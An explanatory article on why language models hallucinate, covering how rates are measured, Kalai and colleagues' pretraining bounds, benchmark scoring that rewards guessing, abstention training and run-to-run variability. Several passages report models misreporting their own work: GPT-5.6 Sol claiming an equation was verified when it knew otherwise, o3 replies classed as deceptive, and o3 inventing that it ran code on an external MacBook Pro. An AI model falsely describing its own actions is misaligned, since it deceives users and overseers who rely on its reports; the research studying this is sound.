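# Hallucination in generative AI models: why it appears unpredictably and how testing after release can detect it

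## What a hallucination is and how it is counted

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example. Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the company's research on the subject. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong. When asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates.

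The large language model behind such a chatbot produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might assign most of the probability to "Canberra" and a little to "Sydney". If the software happens to pick "Sydney", the model continues from text that contains the error, and the rest of the paragraph will often read as though nothing had gone wrong. The procedure has no built-in step that looks up the claim. Developers can attach a search tool, but the model still writes its answer about the search results one token at a time.

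The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. Nobody has marked the statements in that text as true or false; according to OpenAI, the model is given only positive examples of fluent language. In post-training, which covers everything after that, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on answers that people or other models have scored. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. Many recent models are also trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, describes this kind of training.

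Fluent prose is the most dependable result of pretraining. A model can be just as fluent about a date that never appeared in its training text as about one that appeared ten thousand times, so fluency is not evidence of truth. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) leave fluency out of their definition of hallucination because it "draws no useful boundary" when nearly every output of a current model is fluent.

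### What counts

Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt, because such an answer gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Broader definitions are also in use, such as the one in *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), which includes anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis.

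When a model lacks the answer, it can abstain instead of hallucinating, either by declining to answer or by saying it does not know. Hedged guesses fall in between. Kim and colleagues count "I am not sure but maybe ..." as expressing uncertainty, while a scorer who counts a reply as an abstention only if it contains no answer will mark the same guess wrong.

The term "hallucination" is disputed, partly because psychiatrists use it for a perception without an external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites Venkit and colleagues' objection that a language model produces text without regard to its truth, rather than misperceiving anything. Some researchers prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation", but "hallucination" remains the usual term.

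A hallucination differs from a lie, which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. Language models can also do something close to lying. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, "even though it knew it had not". OpenAI classifies such cases as deception, meaning a reply that misrepresents the model's own reasoning or actions, and tests for it separately. But the two categories overlap. In one deception test for GPT-5, OpenAI asked questions about charts after removing the charts, and it classed 87% of the replies from its earlier model o3 as deceptive. OpenAI's report on the test also describes earlier models in this situation as hallucinating answers. An outsider who sees only the final reply usually cannot tell whether it is a hallucination or deception.

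*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and uses "factuality" for agreement with the world. By this definition, outdated facts and errors copied from bad sources are not hallucinations. A model whose training text ends in 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, which correctly reproduces its training text. A model that repeats a popular misconception found on thousands of web pages is also reproducing what it was trained on. The distinction matters because fresh documents can correct an outdated fact, whereas training a model to decline when uncertain reduces invention but adds no knowledge. It is also hard to apply from outside, because someone who has not seen the training data can only guess what a model learned from it. A fact-checker using the web marks invented, outdated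 and copied claims all as false, so most published rates mix them.

Whether a claim counts as a hallucination also depends on what it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who tests general knowledge would call it correct. Researchers first used the term for machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence, then for summaries containing anything the document did not support, even if it was true. Its use for claims that are false about the world spread later, as language models became more capable.

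Hallucinations are also harder to count when a model works from supplied documents, because its output can contradict them or add claims they don't support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine would contradict the article, while one that added the vaccine's price, which the article doesn't mention, would be unsupported but might still be true. Liu and colleagues therefore sort claims into true, false and unknown, and count only the false ones as hallucinations, which is stricter than the definition at the head of this section. Before checking any claims, evaluators have to decide which reference to use, which source prevails when two conflict, and how to treat claims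 that nobody can verify.

### Wrong out of what?

Even with the definition settled, "hallucination rate" can mean several different things. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 16. Those 24 errors are 24% of all the questions, 28.6% of the 84 it attempted, and 60% of the 40 it didn't get right. The last figure measures how often, on those 40 questions, the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

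All three denominators are in use. OpenAI divides by all questions when it reports results on SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) of short factual questions. Bang and colleagues divide by the questions that the model did not refuse. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the third denominator, as does *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a medical test that identifies refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses a fourth definition, the share of cases in which a model answered when it should have abstained, and one of its tests consists entirely of cases in which the model should abstain.

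The choice can reverse a ranking. The table below compares the worked example with two OpenAI models, whose SimpleQA results without web access come from the *GPT-5 System Card*. The abstention figure for gpt-5-thinking is the total minus the right and wrong answers.

| | Worked example | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 55% | 22% |
| Wrong | 24% | 40% | 26% |
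| Abstained | 16% | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 24% | 40% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 28.6% | 42.1% | 54.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 88.9% | 33.3% |

The small model hallucinates less by the first and third measures but more by the second, because more than half the answers it gives are wrong. The second measure is the one that matters to someone who reads only the answers and skips the refusals. The third covers only what a model does when it lacks the right answer, not how often that happens, so a model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong, and never abstains, has a hallucination rate of 100%. The first measure has the opposite weakness, since a model that refuses every question scores 0%.

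Two models that know the same amount can have very different hallucination rates if one abstains more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about particular people, places and things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description for 38.8% of the subjects. Over all questions, Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often.

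How well a model can judge when to abstain depends partly on its calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and a developer can set a confidence threshold below which it should decline to answer. Rougher signals can also work. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the information each question required and score their confidence in each item. The models were to answer only if the average score reached 0.90. Şenol does not treat these scores as calibrated probabilities. On 817 multiple-choice questions built around common misconceptions, the models answered 87.6% of the questions, and the share of all questions answered wrongly was 8.9%, compared with 13.1% when they had to answer everything. Part of this improvement came from answering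 fewer questions, since the error rate among attempted questions fell less, from 13.1% to 10.3%.

### Claims and responses

Figures called "hallucination rate" can also differ in what they count, because real replies usually contain many claims, while short quiz questions have one answer each. The claim-level rate is the share of factual claims that are false, and the response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. If a short biography makes ten factual claims and one of them, the year of a prize, is wrong, the claim-level rate is 10% and the response-level rate is 100%.

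Over many answers, the relation between the claim-level and response-level error rates depends on how the errors are distributed among the answers. If ten biographies contain ten claims each and five of the hundred claims are false, the claim-level rate is 5%. The response-level rate is 50% if the five errors fall in five different biographies and 10% if they all fall in one. If each claim were false with the same probability *p*, independently of the rest, an answer with *n* claims would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 40% for *p* = 5% and *n* = 10. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* also notes that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level ones because most responses contain many claims.

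OpenAI published both kinds of figure for GPT-5 in the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. Another model with web access checked responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. For o3, 12.7% of claims were false and 22.0% of responses contained a major error. The second figure is surprisingly low, because at nearly nine claims per response, the formula gives an error in about 70% of responses. The main reason is probably that the claim-level figure includes minor errors and the response-level figure doesn't. Errors may also cluster in particular responses, and the chart does not separate the two effects.

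The size of an improvement also depends on whether claims or responses are counted. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, false claims fell from 12.7% to 4.5%, a reduction of 65%, while responses with a major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%, a reduction of 78%. Answer length affects both measures. If accuracy per claim stays the same, longer answers raise the response-level rate, while padding answers with safe, obvious statements lowers the claim-level rate. Definitions can also differ within one company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "response-level hallucination rate" to cover any error in the answer, major or minor, whereas the response figures above count only major errors.

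### How often, and of what kinds

Finding out how often a public model hallucinates, and what kinds of hallucination it produces, requires data from its use. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the SimpleQA questions wrong and made false claims at a rate of 4.5% on the ChatGPT prompts. The two figures differ in unit and in the model's access to the web, but they also come from different questions, and a quiz cannot show what mix of questions people will bring to a model. The kinds of error depend on that mix too. For example, a model can misreport the terms of a lease only if somebody gives it a lease. A list of error types drawn up beforehand will also lack those that nobody has thought of.

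User complaints come from real use, but they are a poor measure of how often models hallucinate. OpenAI tests its models on conversations that users have flagged for factual errors, and it warns in the Astra card that error rates in these conversations should be much higher than the true rates in production. Flagged conversations can show what some errors look like, but estimating how common errors are requires checking conversations that nobody flagged.

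## Why training produces confident false statements

The mix of questions matters because training leaves a model far more reliable on some facts than on others. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue that pretraining would lead a model to write falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. The paper is a revised version of their September 2025 paper, which was the basis for OpenAI's article on hallucination.

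Language models make false statements partly because predicting text well doesn't ensure that the text they generate is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should treat such sentences as likely, because people write many of them. But a model that generates such sentences from scratch will get nearly all of them wrong, because nothing in its training lets it determine who ate what.

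### From writing statements to judging them

The 2025 argument compares writing with an easier job, which is to look at a finished statement and say whether it is valid. Take all the plausible texts in some domain and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones, which can include "I don't know", and a set *E* of errors. The training data contain only valid texts. Now build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. A base model, meaning one that has had pretraining and nothing else, can take this test because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. OpenAI's 2025 paper proves that

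err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the rule gets wrong. |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If *A* is the set of texts above the threshold, δ is the absolute difference between the total probability of *A* under the model and under the training distribution.

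The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test, half of which is divided equally among the false statements. If the rule accepts a false statement, that statement is only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. If the rule rejects some true statements, their share of the test is half their share of the training text. The model puts the same total probability below the threshold as the training text does, to within δ. True statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's probability there, since each gets no more than 1/|*E*|, and the rest goes to false statements.

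For example, suppose the data lacks one person's birthday, and the model cannot abstain and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects all of them, including the right one, and is wrong on exactly half the test. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

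For a model that answers prompts, the middle term becomes max<sub>*c*</sub>|*V<sub>c</sub>*| / min<sub>*c*</sub>|*E<sub>c</sub>*|, the largest number of valid responses to any prompt *c* divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. The threshold becomes 1/min<sub>*c*</sub>|*E<sub>c</sub>*|, and the rest stays the same. The proof applies to any model that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

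The bound is informative only when δ is small, as it should be after pretraining. If the total probability the model gave to texts above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling their probabilities slightly down or up would improve its predictions. Pretraining keeps adjusting the model until small changes stop helping, so it should correct such a mismatch. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining and noticeably less well after reinforcement learning. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, but this does not contradict the theorem, because the model gives that reply far more probability than it has in the training text, which makes δ so large that the bound falls to zero or below.

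### Facts that appear only once

The number of birthdays that appear only once in a training set can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch. If the naturalist sets aside one butterfly at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of those 200 and its species is therefore absent from the other 999. The next butterfly caught relates to the 1,000 in almost the same way as the one set aside relates to the 999, so the chance that it belongs to a species the naturalist has not seen is also about 20%. On average, this Good–Turing estimate is too high by at most one divided by the number of butterflies caught.

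In their 2023 paper, Kalai and Vempala applied the estimate to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from other facts by a rule or pattern, as sums can. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues point out that the model's output cannot depend on those missing dates, so they might as well be drawn at random after training. On average, the validity rule therefore does no better than a coin toss for these people, and its mistakes about them amount to about 10% of all birthday statements. The bound doubles this rate, so a calibrated base model errs on at least about 20% of birthdays.

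The share of facts that appear exactly once is the singleton rate, written sr. In full, the 2025 theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% over the random choice of facts and training examples:

err ≥ sr − 2/min<sub>*c*</sub>|*E<sub>c</sub>*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The third allows for sampling error and is not always small. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for 100 million examples, but only about 8% for a million. The same theorem describes a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the singleton rate, apart from sampling error, so calibration alone does not force a model's error rate much above the singleton rate.

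The singleton rate counts mentions rather than people, so "20% of birthday facts" means 20% of birthday statements. Suppose a training set has 1,000 birthday statements, of which 200 concern people mentioned once and 800 concern the same 100 celebrities. The singleton rate is 20%, although two thirds of the people are mentioned only once. The error rate in the theorem also gives more weight to people whom the training text mentions often. Users of a released model may ask about quite different people, so the singleton rate is not enough to determine the error rate in use.

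Putting more honest admissions of ignorance into the training data would not get around the theorem, which already allows for them. A calibrated base model says it doesn't know a certain person's birthday about as often as writers do, and that frequency has no particular connection with whether the birthday was in the model's training data. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound had a similar form, with the share of facts seen once minus a miscalibration term and some small corrections, but it covered only models that write without a prompt and did not include abstention.

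The result fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong. Every capital appears many times in the training data, while the date of death of someone known only from an obituary may appear once. However, a low singleton rate removes only one cause of error. Authors, publishers and libraries list the same book and article titles repeatedly, so the singleton rate for references should be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They explain errors in counting letters in a similar way. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first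 and correctly found one.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on small, closely controlled models. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film facts, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which would explain why the hallucination rate stayed well below the share of facts that appeared only once.

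Miao and Kearns then made models overconfident on purpose by repeating some of the training examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the fine-tuning of the model T5-small, hallucination fell by about 40% and accuracy hardly changed. This is what the theory predicts if calibration is part of the cause. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots, repetition reduced hallucination only when it came early, and then by 8 to 10%. All these models are tiny by current standards and the biographies used in fine-tuning came from templates, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

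### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training, which models go through before public release, reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. Kalai and his co-authors attribute what remains to how developers score their models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing.

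"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science and software repair, and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an "I don't know" that fails to help the user could get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

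OpenAI shows the effect by comparing gpt-5-thinking-mini, whose SimpleQA results appear in the earlier table, with o4-mini, an older small model. The last three rows below give each model's calculated score per 100 questions under different penalties.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
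| Score with 1 point off per error | −51 | −4 |
| Score with 3 points off per error | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error is enough to reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues reran this comparison for the 2026 article and also tried telling both models that wrong answers carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini then almost stopped abstaining. Its share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

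### Confidence targets

As a remedy, Kalai and his co-authors propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions give a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula yields 3, as does the 2026 article.) At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

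Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in school examinations and machine learning. The new part is telling the model the penalty, and adding such instructions to the benchmarks developers already compete on instead of building another hallucination test. When the penalty is hidden, its size can determine whether a cautious model or a bolder one scores higher. Stating the penalty makes it possible for a single model to score best at every setting, and for an evaluator to check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

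To see how scoring affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on four models in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors, but it also lowered accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, for all four models. Accuracy fell from 49% to 36% for Grok 4 and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer judging by accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When scoring deducted one point per error, the safeguard improved all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

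When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard helped at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero. At zero penalty, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the penalty did not eliminate overconfidence, however. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when each error lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

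The argument against benchmark scoring has weaker support than the theorem about pretraining. It shows what a model should do if its training maximizes benchmark scores, but not how much of the hallucination in released models results from this. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains on half of SimpleQA, which is evidence that a developer can train a more cautious model without changes to the leaderboards. The paper also acknowledges that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot, so good behavior under explicit penalties may not carry over to ordinary use.

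### Is hallucination inevitable?

The pretraining bound does not show that every language model must hallucinate. OpenAI's 2025 paper describes a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates if the database is correct, but it is of little use for most of what people want from a chatbot. The practical question is how many questions a model can answer while keeping its errors rare. Kalai and Vempala had warned in 2023, despite their paper's title, against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

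Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, do claim such a proof, by a different route. They treat a model as a computable function from questions to answers, and they define hallucination as a failure to match a function *f* that assigns one correct answer to each question. They number the models in some set, for example all those that run within a certain kind of time limit, and they number all possible questions. They then choose *f* so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. Georg Cantor used the same diagonal argument to show that there are more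 real numbers than whole numbers.

Xu and colleagues' proof is valid, but it has little bearing on how often a chatbot misstates a birthday. They define the correct answers so that the models will miss them, and the facts people ask about were not chosen that way. They concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge, such as a search engine. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer. It still defends a looser kind of inevitability, because a model has to generalize from limited experience to an open-ended world, and nothing guarantees that its generalizations will be correct.

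Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give the most direct reply to the diagonal argument. Infinitely many questions can still make up a negligible share of those people ask. A model that failed on every question longer than a million pages would fail on infinitely many questions, but its users would never notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good data, a suitable training method and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, developers could bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as they like. They conclude that if real models hallucinate often, the cause is the data or the algorithms rather than the limit shown by the diagonal argument.

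Their theorem concerns what is possible in principle, and "enough" data may be more than anyone can collect. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once even as the collection grows, so adding more text of the same sort would not eliminate these singletons. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another impossibility argument. It concerns the step in which a model combines its pieces of information into a response, and the conditions under which that step cannot have every desirable property. None of these proofs gives an error rate for a particular released model.

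### Bad data, hard problems and fine-tuning

The pretraining theorems don't cover mistakes that models copy from their training data. Post-training removes some of these, including certain common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Models also make mistakes on questions unlike those they trained on. OpenAI's 2025 paper suggests that some models may wrongly answer "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" for this reason. Other questions have definite answers that would take too long to compute, such as what a message encrypted with a strong cipher contains. A model can only decline to answer these questions or make something up.

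Fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from sample questions and answers, can cause further hallucinations. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model was trained to answer questions without documents to consult. The researchers varied how many of the examples contained facts that the model had not learned in pretraining. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the rest. Once it had learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to their number, even though the new facts were correct. The usual explanation is that rewarding a model for stating things it has no basis for teaches it to do so in general.

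*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that when a model is asked a question outside its knowledge, its answer tends to resemble the answers given for unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. If those answers contained specific names and dates, the model will produce names and dates, but it can learn to say "I don't know" if developers relabel the examples that way. Work discussed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts. Fine-tuning a released model to update it may therefore make it less reliable on questions unrelated to the update.

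### Training models to abstain

Several groups have since built penalties for wrong answers into training. A common reinforcement learning scheme gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The model then earns the most reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the TruthRL method sets λ to 1, for a threshold of 50%, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of λ. The paper's own method gives finer control over the confidence target, and in its experiments models largely kept their general abilities.

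*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" can cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward sets the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. *CalibraRL* (2026) extends abstention training to models that answer from supplied documents, and uses an answer's average token probability as a rough measure of confidence. Someone who cannot retrain a model can still state the rewards in the prompt and add instructions that encourage humility and truthfulness, as *I-CALM* (2026) does.

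None of these methods will catch an error that the model makes with high confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not be a random guess. A model that has learned a popular misconception may assign it 95% confidence, so a rule to abstain below 75% will not prevent the error.

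## Why a particular error is hard to predict

The rarity of a kind of fact roughly predicts how often a model will get such facts wrong, but not which answers will be wrong. Even the pretraining theory has this limit. Kalai and Vempala prove a version of their bound that covers several types of fact at once, with a separate minimum error rate for each type, such as article references or social media posts. The bound applies to a share of the model's output, so it can't show whether a particular reference will be wrong.

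### Predicting rates

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked the 8,913 references they received against bibliographic databases. Each reference got a quality score from 0 to 1, based on how well its details matched a real publication and whether it was relevant to the topic. For the 16 models in the main analysis, the scores roughly followed the formula

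quality = σ(1.48 log<sub>10</sub> *P* + 0.46 log<sub>10</sub> *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex index, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training data. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.81 for climate change, which has 1.2 million works, and 0.35 for preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

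The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. Models of the same size differed by up to 0.23, so how a developer trains a model also matters. Each score in the analysis is an average over about ten references, so even a formula that fit the scores perfectly would not show which references the model had made up. Matthew Smith co-founded the checking service, but his co-authors tested it separately against human judgments and found that it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

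Predictions can be more accurate when researchers control the data. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) fitted a formula to models trained on synthetic facts and used it to predict hallucination rates in fine-tuned models. The average relative error was 8%, so a prediction for a true rate of 25% would typically be off by about two percentage points. The formula requires knowing the relative popularity of competing facts, which is hard to measure for real-world knowledge.

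A concept's rarity predicts errors better in some settings than in others. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes the link between rarity and fabrication as well established, and reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones. But *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), which had models assign standard codes to medical terms, found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a concept was and how often models hallucinated its code, so frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. The study measured frequency in hospital discharge summaries, which may not resemble the models' training data.

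Fame does not reliably predict errors either. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be things that were more popular than the right answer or appeared more often alongside the subject of the question. But in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous.

Even a good estimate of a model's error rate may not help much in predicting whether a particular answer is wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had the model LLaMA-3-8B complete factual sentences about subjects of varying popularity. It was right on only 5% of sentences about the least popular subjects, so someone who predicted an error every time would have been right 95% of the time. For the most popular subjects it was right 52% of the time, so the same prediction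 would have been right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, predicting that every answer is correct is 98% accurate but misses every error.

### What changes from one run to the next

The same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next, because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness. If a model gives a 70% probability to the right year of an event and 30% to a wrong one, about three in ten people who ask will get the wrong year. This randomness helps explain how a chatbot could give three different titles for Kalai's dissertation.

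A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, but answers to the same prompt still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is most probable when two are almost tied. A model's answer to one person can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

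To measure the effect, Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, and the company did not check the rest of the text for errors. When it changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without it. Such a fix makes errors repeatable, which helps with testing, but doesn't make the answers more accurate.

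Small changes in wording can also cause errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on trivia questions that each had consistently answered correctly over six attempts, this time after a short introduction. One introduction was a childlike request for help with a big school project, and the other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test. The paper reports that the models then got between about 2% and 20% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the introduction. The Alice and Bob text was not neutral, since it included deliberate spelling mistakes and advised guessing over leaving a blank, but the school project text did neither. The two introductions also caused different errors. Of the questions that a model missed after at least one of them, it missed only 30% to 50% after both.

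Errors can also carry over from earlier in a conversation, because the model's own replies become part of the text it continues. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) cites research on this "snowballing", in which a first wrong answer leads to increasingly elaborate false explanations. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* describes an example from the research lab Transluce. OpenAI's o3 wrote that it had run computer code, which it could not do. When challenged, it wrote that it had used an external MacBook Pro and copied the result into ChatGPT. Someone who asks the original question in a new conversation may never see the error.

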